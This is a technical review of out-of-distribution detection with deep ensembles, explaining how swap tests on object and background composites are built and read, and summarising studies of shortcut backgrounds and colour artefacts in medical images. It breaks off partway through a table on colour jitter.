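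To test whether a wide network is a hidden ensemble, Kirsch selected ten different subsets of its connections and used them as an ensemble. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. But the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting clothing than the original network when he scored both by entropy. He treats hidden ensembling as a hypothesis that fits these results, not as an established cause.

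Later work suggests that the collapse can be avoided and is only partial. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) trained members with a loss designed to make their predictions conflict. Epistemic uncertainty then fell with more data and rose with model size, as expected, and performance did not drop. The tests covered only simple fully connected networks.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied much larger models and found that disagreement shrank slowly. In the Delphi family of language models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the visible part of the loss to about 63% of its former value and the invisible part to about 47%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of the members' avoidable error as the models grew, although this estimate depends on an uncertain figure for how predictable text can be. In the researchers' own character-level models, extra training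 data hardly changed the disagreement after an early phase. Language models also disagreed more on specialized text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on web pages. This is encouraging for detection, but the researchers compared averages and didn't compute an AUROC for individual passages.

### Can the wrong question give a useful answer?

A score can be useful without measuring the right quantity if it is correlated with that quantity. Classifiers tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, and averaging five networks improved detection in Xia and Bouganis's experiments. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable benchmark results, but they show that the correlation isn't guaranteed and identify inputs on which it fails. How often it fails in a particular application has to be measured.

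They go further and call some of the error irreducible. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features and examples of both kinds. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect, and they treat this gap as error that no detector using those features could remove. But a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. An ensemble also has several sets of features, so an image that looks familiar in one network's features may stand out in another's. A fair estimate of an ensemble's irreducible error would need an oracle that uses all the members' features at once.

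The oracle consistently beat the best practical detector, so the features contained information that the detectors didn't use. Li and colleagues found that the features most useful for detecting one OOD set often worked poorly for another, so a developer without OOD examples can't know which ones to rely on.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and describes its result as complementary to theirs. It reports a similar gap on other data, but traces part of the failure on one benchmark to a training class that had ended up in the OOD set. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some failures that seem to show that the question is misspecified may therefore come from a faulty test, as the zebra example also suggests.

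Another position paper, *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, proposes keeping the detectors but changing their task. It argues that they effectively measure how well the training data support an input, and should therefore be used to warn of subtle changes in appearance that make a network less accurate. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, it estimates that this use would cut expected costs per patient by more than 40%. The proposal fits failure detection better than new-class detection. It requires uncertainty to rise when accuracy falls, which is a weaker requirement than recognizing every new class.

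### Pretraining and an "anything else" class

Li and colleagues recommend extensive pretraining on many classes for classifiers used as detectors. A network trained to distinguish many kinds of object is more likely to have features that separate an airplane from a dog. Across 54 single models, the AUROC of the largest softmax probability generally rose with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the results varied more and depended on the pretraining data. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well on ImageNet-OOD, but ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, so its classes weren't new to those models.

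The most natural fix, in their view, is to add a class for everything else, so that the network chooses between "cat", "dog" and "neither". But "neither" then means whatever its training examples have in common. They tested this with a network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since these resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Giving every member of an ensemble the same extra class would not fix this, because all the members would learn "neither" from the same cups and skyscrapers.

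## How is a swap test built and read?

A high AUROC doesn't show which cue the detector used. Suppose every cat and dog in the ID test set sits in a room, and every airplane in the OOD set stands on a runway. One ensemble might respond to the airplanes and another only to the runways, yet both could have an AUROC of 0.95, because the object and the background always change together.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, ran a check that exposes this problem on a single object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds. They scored how unfamiliar the contents of each box were. AUROC was 94.5% with PASCAL-VOC photographs as ID and OpenImages photographs as OOD. They then placed boxes of the same sizes where the network had found no object. If the score depended only on objects, AUROC for these background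 boxes should have been about 50%, but it was 73.5%. In the other three pairs of datasets, background-box AUROC was within 6 points of 50%.

This check shows that the score can partly separate two collections when the box contains no object, but not how much the background contributes when an object is there. A swap test measures that contribution by exchanging one region of an image, or its source, holding the rest fixed, and recording the change in score.

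### The ImageNet-9 experiments

The design comes from research on classifiers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in the Mixed-Same version, and from an image of a random class in Mixed-Rand. They measured the accuracy of single networks, not OOD detection.

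A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was 96.3% accurate on the original images, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. Of the 20.7 points lost between the original images and Mixed-Rand, the 14.3 between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand measure the effect of the background's class. The other 6.4 were lost even when the new background suited the class. They reflect the cutting and pasting, together with the loss of anything helpful in the object's original background.

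To adapt this design to an ensemble detector, a researcher replaces accuracy with the score U(x) and adds objects from unfamiliar classes.

### Building the four combinations

For the cats, dogs and airplanes, the procedure is:

1. **Choose the factors.** Here they are the object (pet or airplane) and the background (room or runway). The two kinds of background must really differ. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from the observation that OOD images generally share similar background regions with ID images. If both sets showed mostly grass, exchanging their backgrounds would test very little.
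2. **Separate each object from its background.** General segmentation software can do this, or a researcher can train a small model for the task. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, needed only 287 labelled images for a collection of birds. Their model labels square patches as object or background. Smaller patches follow the outline more closely but are harder to learn to label.
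3. **Fill the holes left in the backgrounds**, using the same method for rooms and runways.
4. **Make all four combinations**: pet in room, pet on runway, airplane in room and airplane on runway. Put each object on both kinds of background at the same size and position.
5. **Score every composite with the frozen ensemble.** Retraining on composites would produce a different detector.
6. **Compare paired scores, then compute AUROC.**

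### A worked example

Suppose the composites have the following mean ensemble entropies. The numbers are invented and in bits, so the maximum for two classes is 1.

| | Room (ID background) | Runway (OOD background) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog (ID object) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Airplane (OOD object) | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Moving a pet from a room to a runway raises the score by 0.40, and moving an airplane raises it by 0.45. The background effect is the average of the two, 0.425. Replacing a pet with an airplane raises the score by 0.10 in a room and 0.15 on a runway, so the object effect is 0.125.

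An ordinary test compares only two cells, pets in rooms and airplanes on runways. Their scores differ by 0.55, exactly the sum of the two effects. The background accounts for 77% of that difference, so this ensemble responds mostly to runways.

Even the pictures of pets in rooms are composites, with the animal from one photograph and the room from another. If the unedited photographs of the same pets average 0.22, pasting adds 0.08. A researcher who compared unedited pets with pets on runways would therefore put the background effect for pets at 0.48 instead of 0.40. Comparing only composites removes the extra 0.08 if pasting adds the same amount in every cell.

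Using all four cells also helps control for unusual pairings of object and background. A dog on a runway or an airplane in a living room might raise the score because the combination is odd. If the oddity adds the same amount to both mixed cells, it cancels out of both effects, whereas it would not cancel in a test that used only pets.

### Why paired scores and AUROC can differ

Suppose three dogs score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 in rooms, and 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55 on runways. The change of background consistently raises each dog's score by 0.05. But scores vary more between dogs than between backgrounds, so the runway image has the higher score in only six of the nine possible pairs of a room image and a runway image, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

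The paired differences show whether the background changes the score, and AUROC shows how useful that change would be to a detector that scores each dog only once. A researcher should also report the spread of the differences, because their mean can be near zero even when some scores rise and others fall.

Combining 100 dogs with 100 runways gives 10,000 composites, but only 100 distinct dogs and 100 distinct runways. To estimate the uncertainty of an effect, a researcher should therefore resample the dogs and runways, not the individual composites.

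### Is the cue sufficient or necessary?

A cue is sufficient if the detector flags an otherwise familiar image that contains it, and necessary if the detector stops flagging an unfamiliar image once the cue is removed. Changing the detector's threshold for flagging images can change whether a cue meets either definition.

In the worked example, take a threshold of 0.5 and suppose every image scores exactly its cell's mean. The ensemble flags a dog on a runway, so the new background is sufficient. It accepts an airplane in a room, so the new background is also necessary. The airplane itself is neither. Other results would have other readings, as long as the ensemble accepts pets in rooms:

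| Composites flagged | Reading |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of runway image | The new background is sufficient and necessary |
| Both kinds of airplane image | The new object is sufficient and necessary |
| All except pets in rooms | Either is sufficient, and neither is necessary |
| Only airplanes on runways | Both are necessary, and neither is sufficient |
| None | The original separation may depend on something the composites lack, such as a difference in source |

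Lowering the threshold to 0.35 moves the example from the first row to the third, because the airplane in a room scores 0.40. The scores do not change, so calling a cue "necessary" means little without stating the threshold.

Xiao and colleagues tested both properties for classification. To test sufficiency, they replaced each object with a tiled strip of its own background. Networks trained on full photographs of the nine classes classified 42% to 46% of these images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on all of ImageNet classified only 12% to 21% correctly. The test images were the same, so whether a background is sufficient depends on the network as well as the image.

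An image counted as needing its background if a network classified the full image correctly but misclassified it when the same object had a random background. About 35% of images met this test. That probably overstates how many images need their backgrounds, because a random background can mislead a network and pasting the object causes some errors by itself.

### How editing creates new cues

The ensemble has never trained on composites, so traces of editing may look unfamiliar to it. A cut-out dog can have a hard edge, a thin strip of its old carpet, or light from the wrong direction. These traces may be stronger in some cells than in others. A strip of dark carpet is hard to see in another dark room but stands out against pale concrete. If the traces are stronger on the runway, pasting adds more than 0.08 there, and part of the apparent background effect comes from the editing.

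Filling a hole can also leave an outline that reveals what was there. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds and tested it on images with the objects removed. The network was about 23% accurate, roughly twice chance, apparently because the size of the hole correlated with the class.

Inpainting software fills holes with plausible content generated from the surroundings. The result looks better than a black rectangle, but the software may add a new object. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because it might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect, and insects were one of their classes.

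Inpainting can also produce a convincing image without removing the cue. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used inpainting to erase lesions from medical images and asked two trainee physicians to review the results without telling them which images were edited. The physicians could barely distinguish edited images from unedited ones, but they still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of images with erased lesions.

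### Controls for editing

The basic control is to paste in a region from the same distribution, as Mixed-Same does. This measures how much the procedure itself hurts performance when the swapped factor stays familiar.

For edits that erase something, Gurram adds a control edit on the same image. He moves a mask of the same shape to another place and inpaints there with the same software, leaving the lesion intact. Subtracting the effect of this edit from that of erasing the lesion removes the effect common to both. Another control inpaints a ring just outside the lesion to test whether the location of the edit matters. He tested models that answer questions about images, but the same subtraction works for an uncertainty score.

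Some editors regenerate the whole image from a written instruction, so there is no mask to move. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead prompts the editor to reproduce the image unchanged. On 500 examples, removing an object shifted a model's answer probabilities by 0.061 more than this empty edit did (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.081). For such editors, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) also requires enough change inside the intended region and very little outside it.

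For pasted images, a researcher can vary the mask. Cutting close to the dog, cutting a few pixels wider and softening the edge should all give about the same background effect. If softening the edge halves the effect, the seam probably caused much of it. All four cells should use the same blending, since softening only the runway images would introduce another difference.

The object's size must also stay fixed. Lee and colleagues found that their score depended strongly on box size. With PASCAL-VOC as ID, ranking each box only against familiar boxes of similar size raised AUROC from 74.2% to 91.8%, averaged over two OOD sets. If the airplanes in a swap test were larger than the dogs, part of the score change attributed to the object could come from its size.

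Before anyone sees the scores, people should then check that each image's label is still correct. A dog composite must still clearly show a dog, and a runway must not contain another airplane or a cat. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, exclude failed edits and those with obvious artifacts, but they also keep only pairs in which removing the cue changes the output by a minimum amount. That minimum suits their purpose of tracing a known cue through a network's layers, but in a swap test it would inflate the average effect by excluding images on which the cue made little or no difference.

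A last control is to run the test on an ensemble whose cue the researcher already knows. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes suitable ensembles. It pools the digits 1 to 9 into three classes, uses the digit 0 as the OOD class, and trains deep ensembles on images in which a single coloured pixel in the corner reveals the class. Changing only the pixel should affect the outputs of an ensemble that relies on it. If the swap test shows no effect there, a null result on real photographs is weak evidence of no effect.

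### Other ways to change one factor

Pasting is the natural way to exchange whole objects or backgrounds, but it isn't the only kind of swap.

| Method | What changes | What should stay fixed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | The object or the background | The other region | Seams and mismatched light |
| Recolouring | The colour of one region | Shape, texture and position | Unnatural colours |
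| Masking | Whether a region is visible | The rest of the image | The fill and its outline |
| Changing the source | The camera, site or processing | The object and the scene | Differences in framing or lighting |

Recolouring is the narrowest change. Anthony and colleagues tested detection methods, including a deep ensemble, by recolouring the colour charts that appear in some photographs of skin. They shifted each colour channel by a constant amount, which changed a chart's average colour but kept its texture. They recoloured in both directions, turning red, orange and yellow charts black and turning green, blue, black and grey ones the average colour of a skin lesion. If recolouring itself made a chart look unfamiliar, both changes should have raised the score, whereas a true effect of colour should raise it in one direction and lower it in the other.

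Masking can test whether a cue is sufficient or necessary. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, track a single network's competency score, which estimates the probability that the network's answer is right and takes into account how familiar the image is. One of their methods hides everything except one region to test whether that region is sufficient to lower the score. Another alters one region and keeps the rest to test whether that region is necessary. They tried blur, noise, black, white and average colours as fills, and kept whichever worked best. A researcher measuring the size of an effect should choose the fill in advance or report the results for every fill tried.

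A change of source is harder to isolate, because sensor noise and compression affect the whole image and can't be cut out with a mask. The cleanest swap is to photograph the same objects with two cameras. Researchers can also hold the source fixed and change only the class. *ICONIC-444* (2026) photographs foods and foreign objects in the same sorting machine, against the same blue backlight. This avoids pasting, although transparent objects such as glass still caused reflections and overexposure.

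Generative software can make an image look as if it came from another source, but it may also alter the object in the image. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) found that stronger edits to retinal scans preserved the patient's identity less well. A researcher who edits images this way has to measure whether the object has changed.

### Why the components need separate results

Average entropy and mutual information, the two parts of ensemble entropy, may respond to different cues. The cells of the worked example could split like this:

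| Composite | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet in room | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Pet on runway | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Airplane in room | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Airplane on runway | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| **Background effect** | **0.425** | **0.405** | **0.020** |
| **Object effect** | **0.125** | **0.005** | **0.120** |

Here a runway makes each member less certain but hardly affects how much the members disagree, while an airplane makes them disagree more but hardly affects how certain each one is. The detector responds mainly to backgrounds when its score is ensemble entropy or average entropy, and mainly to objects when its score is mutual information. A researcher who reported only ensemble entropy would conclude that the ensemble barely responds to airplanes, although its members disagree about them.

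Real ensembles may not divide so clearly, and a cue can affect disagreement without making mutual information the better score. The effects on the two components sum to the effect on mean entropy, but AUROCs don't add this way, so each score needs a separate AUROC for each swap.

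## What do swaps of backgrounds and image regions show?

Several studies have changed the background, colour or small details of images and measured how networks respond. None of those described here tested a deep ensemble's detection score on all four combinations of familiar or new objects and familiar or new backgrounds. Conclusions about ensembles therefore rely partly on results from single networks and partly on experiments that measured accuracy or disagreement instead of AUROC.

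### When the background predicts the label

If most waterbirds in the training images are on water and most landbirds are on land, a network can use the background as a shortcut to classify most of the images. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) tests how such a shortcut affects detection. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset with these two classes and two kinds of background, and varies r, the share of each class shown on its usual background. At r = 0.5, the background gives no information about the class. At r = 0.9, 90% of waterbirds are on water and 90% of landbirds are on land.

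They trained single ResNet-18 networks, not ensembles, and scored images by energy. Their "spurious" OOD images showed water or land without a bird, so the background was familiar but neither known class was present. They also used the conventional OOD sets iSUN and LSUN, which contain scenes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR@95.

| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
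|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land without birds | 88.5% / 59.9% | 81.0% / 74.2% | 79.8% / 74.4% |
| iSUN | 91.9% / 19.7% | 91.8% / 43.2% | 82.5% / 57.4% |
| LSUN | 90.8% / 22.6% | 90.1% / 43.3% | 84.6% / 52.7% |
| SVHN | 95.7% / 15.3% | 95.6% / 25.5% | 93.3% / 43.9% |

The fairest comparison is along each row, where the OOD images stay the same and the training data change. Detection got worse in every row as the correlation strengthened. For the scenes without birds, AUROC fell by 8.7 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, but this is less than twice the standard error of the difference because results varied so much between the four training runs. The evidence is stronger for iSUN, where FPR@95 nearly tripled, a rise of about four standard errors.

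For iSUN, AUROC hardly changed between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, but FPR@95 more than doubled, possibly because a network that relies on backgrounds becomes less confident in its predictions for waterbirds on land. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images has to accept most of these birds, so it also accepts more unfamiliar images. Ming and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Comparisons between test sets, down a column, are harder to interpret. Even at r = 0.5, where the background didn't predict the label in the training data, the networks accepted 60% of the scenes without birds but at most 23% of the images in any conventional set. A shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The conventional sets differ from Waterbirds in content, background and source, while the scenes without birds have familiar backgrounds.

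The networks' predictions are more direct evidence of the shortcut. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the birdless land scenes as landbirds.

Ming and colleagues found a similar pattern in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to distinguish grey hair from other hair on data in which 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. The spurious OOD images showed bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The networks classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired. AUROC was 82.0% for bald men and between 96.9% and 98.6% for the three conventional OOD sets. Some of this gap would probably exist without the shortcut, because photographs of bald men resemble the training images far more than scenes or house numbers do.

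Scores based on a network's internal features helped mostly with the conventional sets. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 99.5% on those sets and 82.7% on scenes without birds. The largest softmax probability had 92.3% and 79.2%, respectively. GRAM did best on the scenes without birds, at 87.3%, but reached only 68.6% on images of bald men.

### Why an empty lake can get a confident answer

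Ming and colleagues also explain the failure mathematically. In their model, a classifier adds the evidence from the bird to the evidence from the background. The sum is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "waterbird" to the probability of "landbird". In the example below, the numbers are invented and the two classes are equally common.

| Image | Evidence from bird | Evidence from background | Probability of "waterbird" | Entropy |
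|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +2 | +3 | 0.993 | 0.040 |
| Waterbird on land | +2 | −3 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| Lake without a bird | 0 | +3 | 0.953 | 0.191 |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The classifier is confident about the empty lake because nothing in the image offsets the evidence from the water. Entropy therefore ranks a waterbird on land as more unfamiliar than a lake with no bird. Ming and colleagues prove that, in their model, strong enough background evidence can produce any chosen level of confidence on some image without a known object. They also show that a classifier can rely on the background even when its training requires the same decision rule to work in every environment.

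An ensemble whose members all learned this rule would also be confident about the lake, though in practice members might learn different rules.

### What happens when the shortcut is missing

*Trust Me, I Know the Way* tested deep ensembles on images that lacked a shortcut present in their training data. Each ensemble had three members and classified digits into three groups, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. In one version, described earlier, the shortcut was a single coloured pixel. In another, whole images were coloured red, green or blue according to class. The researchers added the shortcut to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The OOD images were ordinary black-and-white zeros, which had neither a known digit nor the shortcut.

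When at least 95% of the training images were coloured, the members tended to make confident but conflicting predictions for the zeros, with mutual information close to its maximum and average entropy close to zero. The single pixel had a similar but weaker effect. Without a shortcut, both measures varied widely from one zero to another, and few zeros produced complete disagreement. The plotted distributions include only the least confident fifth of predictions, so they don't show the members' predictions for every zero.

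A likely reason for the conflict is that a rule based on colour can't clearly classify an image without colour, so each member's prediction may depend on chance differences in training. The ensembles' accuracy on known digits without the colour cue, where guessing would give about 33%, shows how heavily they relied on it.

| Share of training images with the cue | Accuracy after training with coloured images | Accuracy after training with one coloured pixel |
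|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

Members may have disagreed about the zeros because the digit was new, because the colour was missing, or both. The researchers also tested known digits without colour, which helps separate these explanations. Members generally disagreed less about them than about the zeros. But when every training image was coloured, mutual information was still high for the least confident fifth of known digits. Missing colour can therefore cause disagreement even when the digit is familiar.

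These experiments supply part of a swap test:

| | Colour as in training | No colour |
|---|---|---|
| Known digit | Ordinary familiar image | High disagreement on the least confident images |
| Zero | Not tested | Near-maximum disagreement on many images |

A coloured zero would test whether the ensemble detects the new digit when the shortcut is present. If all members had learned that red means "1 to 3", they might all confidently give that answer for a red zero. The paper acknowledges that members can avoid conflict by learning the same shortcut. It reports no AUROC. A test of coloured known digits against uncoloured zeros could produce a high AUROC even if the ensemble responded mainly to the missing colour.

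When every training image had the coloured pixel, members disagreed at first but began to agree again later in training. Ensembles of five also disagreed strongly after training on coloured images, but the single pixel had a weaker effect than full colour.

### Reshuffled and unseen backgrounds

A misleading shortcut may have a different effect from a missing one. Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), compared the two. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each digit its own set of N backgrounds. A network could therefore learn the label by memorizing which backgrounds went with which digit, though this became harder as N grew.

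He then changed the backgrounds in two ways. The reshuffled test kept the training backgrounds but assigned each set to a different digit, so the background was associated with the wrong digit. The unseen test used new photographs that weren't associated with any particular digit. All the test images showed digits from 0 to 9. He measured classification accuracy, not uncertainty or AUROC, so the thesis doesn't test OOD detection.

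For LeNet, a small convolutional network, ensembles of eight were more accurate than single networks:

| Backgrounds per digit | Test backgrounds | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | Unseen | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Reshuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With four backgrounds per digit, averaging helped much more when the backgrounds were unseen than when they were misleading. This is consistent with the results for coloured digits. Members that share a shortcut should make the same mistake when the shortcut is misleading, and may make different mistakes when it is missing. But unseen backgrounds also change how the images look, so Hidayat cautions against comparing the two tests directly.

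He also measured how often the prediction matched the digit paired with the background in training. With very few backgrounds per digit, this rate was close to 100%, and adding members didn't lower it. With eight backgrounds per digit, it fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. The rate comes from the averaged prediction, so we can't tell whether each member relied less on the background or whether averaging cancelled mistakes that the members made on different images.

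Averaging several similar networks can improve accuracy this much only if they make different mistakes. A disagreement score might therefore flag some of the reshuffled images at N = 8. At the smallest values of N, the members mostly choose the same wrong digit, so a score based on their choices would probably miss the reshuffled images. Hidayat didn't measure the members' confidence, so both predictions are untested.

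The benefit of averaging also depended on the training loss, which was squared error in the main results. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, accuracy on the reshuffled test at N = 8 was about 38% for one network and 37% for eight, as inferred from the reported differences. The largest gain from cross-entropy ensembles was 5.3 points, at N = 16. Also at N = 16, an ensemble of two small residual networks scored 25.4 points lower (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 42.5) than one larger network with about the same total number of parameters, although Hidayat had excluded training runs in which these networks failed to learn the original task.

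### Removing an artefact from a medical image

The ensemble studies above use small synthetic images with a known shortcut. Medical images contain marks and objects whose effect on a network is less obvious, such as ink on skin or a pacemaker in an X-ray. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on images without such artefacts and used images with them as the OOD set. They then manually removed the artefact from each OOD image with image processing and compared the network's predictions before and after.

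This comparison can reveal an effect that AUROC alone can't. Suppose a network's top probability is 0.95 for an image with an artefact and 0.60 once the artefact is removed. The artefact made the network more confident, so the image counts as more familiar under a softmax score. Anthony and colleagues summarize the earlier study as finding that real artefacts can produce predictions as confident as those for familiar images. Artefacts that the network associates with one class are therefore harder to detect.

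Anthony and Kamnitsas use this to explain why feature-based methods, which use a network's internal features, usually detected artefacts better than confidence-based methods, which use its outputs. But the feature-based methods were typically worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, both on familiar images and on images with artefacts. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend combining the two kinds of method.

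The usual ensemble scores use the members' output probabilities, so they are confidence-based and may share this weakness. But the finding is about confidence-based methods as a group, not deep ensembles in particular.

### Recolouring marks on skin photographs

Researchers can remove an artefact to test whether it affects a prediction, or recolour it to test whether its appearance matters. Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detectors, including a deep ensemble, on artefacts of different colours. Their main test used networks trained to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign from photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. The OOD images contained either ink or a colour chart.

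They sorted the marks by the distance between their average colour and that of a skin lesion. Red, orange and yellow charts counted as similar, and green, blue, black and grey ones as dissimilar. For ink, red counted as similar, and green, purple and black as dissimilar. Most detectors did better on the similar marks, though we might expect the dissimilar ones to be easier to detect because their colours are further from the lesion's.

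Anthony and colleagues call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Feature-based methods had an average AUROC 7.1 points lower for dissimilar marks than for similar marks across the real ink and chart tests, while confidence-based methods had an average drop of 1.5 points. The drop ranged from 1.5 to 15.8 points among the 17 feature-based methods. Among the 13 confidence-based methods, it ranged from almost nothing to 3.5 points, except for one method that did very slightly better on dissimilar marks.

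The table compares the ensemble using results for three scores on ResNet-18 networks. Its last two rows come from the two-way recolouring of charts described earlier.

| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Largest softmax probability, one network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink: similar / dissimilar | 77.0% / 63.6% | 69.8% / 68.7% | 73.1% / 72.4% |
| Charts: similar / dissimilar | 96.7% / 95.4% | 57.5% / 55.4% | 61.2% / 59.2% |
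| Similar charts: original / turned black | 96.7% / 93.8% | 57.5% / 55.3% | 61.2% / 58.9% |
| Dissimilar charts: original / given the lesion's colour | 95.4% / 96.1% | 55.4% / 61.7% | 59.2% / 60.5% |

For all three scores, AUROC fell when charts similar in colour to the lesion were recoloured black, and rose when dissimilar charts were recoloured to match the lesion. These opposite changes suggest that the colour affected AUROC, rather than the editing itself.

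The ink results are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. The intervals reflect only the variation between the 25 training runs, not the uncertainty from having only 22 photographs with red ink. An AUROC of about 0.77 on these photographs has a standard error of about 0.06 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The abstract reports that Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, but this result depends on those 22 photographs. The chart results are more reliable because they use 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar charts.

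The marks also matter for failure detection. The networks' accuracy was 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink than on familiar photographs, and 9 points lower on those with black ink, so an operator would have good reason to want these images flagged, even though the lesions belong to known classes.

### How the deep ensemble responded to colour

The deep ensemble had five members, and its confidence score was the largest probability in their averaged prediction. With two classes, this score ranks images exactly as ensemble entropy does. Anthony and colleagues didn't score the ensemble by mutual information, so their results don't show whether the members disagreed more about marks of one colour.

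The ensemble's AUROC on the original images was three to four points higher than that of a single network scored in the same way. But it still dropped by an average of 1.37 points for dissimilar colours, almost as much as the single network's 1.59. We would expect averaging to leave this small effect of colour in place if the members shared it, although Anthony and colleagues didn't compare the members individually.

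The ensemble's AUROC on colour charts was only about 60%, so it had little detection ability to lose, and its small drop doesn't show that it detects marks reliably. Mahalanobis distance stayed above 93% in every chart test. The ensemble did better on dissimilar ink, with an AUROC of 72.4% compared with 63.6% for Mahalanobis distance.

Anthony and colleagues repeated the tests with two other architectures, VGG16 and a vision transformer, and with photographs of pills and metal nuts that had ink marks. The metal-nut results are hard to use because Anthony and colleagues label the colours inconsistently. They measured blue ink as slightly closer than black ink to the colour of a nut, but they treat black as the similar colour in their results.

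Excluding the metal nuts leaves nine comparisons for the ensemble across the three architectures. The ensemble detected the similar colour better in seven, by between 0.03 and 2.9 points, and the dissimilar colour better in the other two, by 0.3 points or less. This suggests that ensembles detect similar colours slightly better, though the effect is much smaller than in most feature-based methods.

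### Making the heart darker

The skin tests change the mark but not the lesion. Anthony and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether the region that the network has to classify also matters. They trained networks to distinguish X-rays showing enlarged hearts from X-rays with no findings, using ordinary images, in which the heart appears bright. They trained separate networks on a second set of images, in which they scaled the brightness of the heart region by one third.

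They then added a square covering 1% of each test image at a random position and varied its brightness on a scale from −3 to +3. Networks trained on ordinary hearts detected bright squares better, and AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest squares to the darkest. Networks trained on darkened hearts detected dark squares better, and AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest squares to the brightest.

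This reversal is the strongest evidence that the training images' region of interest affects which artefacts a detector finds. If bright squares were easier to detect in general, they should have remained so after the hearts became dark. However, the experiment used only Mahalanobis distance on single networks, so it doesn't show that the ensemble's weak colour preference has the same cause.

### Why a larger colour change can count for less

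Anthony and colleagues offer an explanation for the feature-based methods. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to changes in a network's features along directions in which those features vary widely among familiar images. If the directions are independent, the squared distance is the sum, over directions, of the squared change divided by the variance among familiar images.

Suppose a red mark changes the features by 2 in a direction with a variance of 1. It adds 2²/1 = 4 to the squared distance. If a black mark changes them by 6 in a direction with a variance of 16, it adds only 6²/16 = 2.25. The black mark therefore gets a lower OOD score even though it changes the features more.

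To check this, they measured how well each direction in one layer of a ResNet-18 separated similar marks from dissimilar ones. Directions with higher variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. That supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to an ensemble scored by its averaged probabilities, because that score doesn't divide changes in the features by their variance.

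The effect depends on which layer a feature-based detector uses. With some layers, Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black ink. Anthony and colleagues chose the best setting separately for each kind of artefact, so their comparisons can involve different layers. A deployed detector would have to use the same settings for every colour. The deep ensemble had only one setting, so its results are easier to compare.

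### Two attempts to reduce the colour effect

One possible remedy is to make the networks less sensitive to colour. Anthony and colleagues retrained them on images with random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, a method called colour jitter. Light jitter reduced accuracy on familiar images by 0.1 points and heavy jitter reduced it by 5.5. The effects on detection varied between methods. For the deep ensemble, AUROC on the ink test changed as follows:

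| Networks and training | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no jitter | 73.1% | 72.4% |
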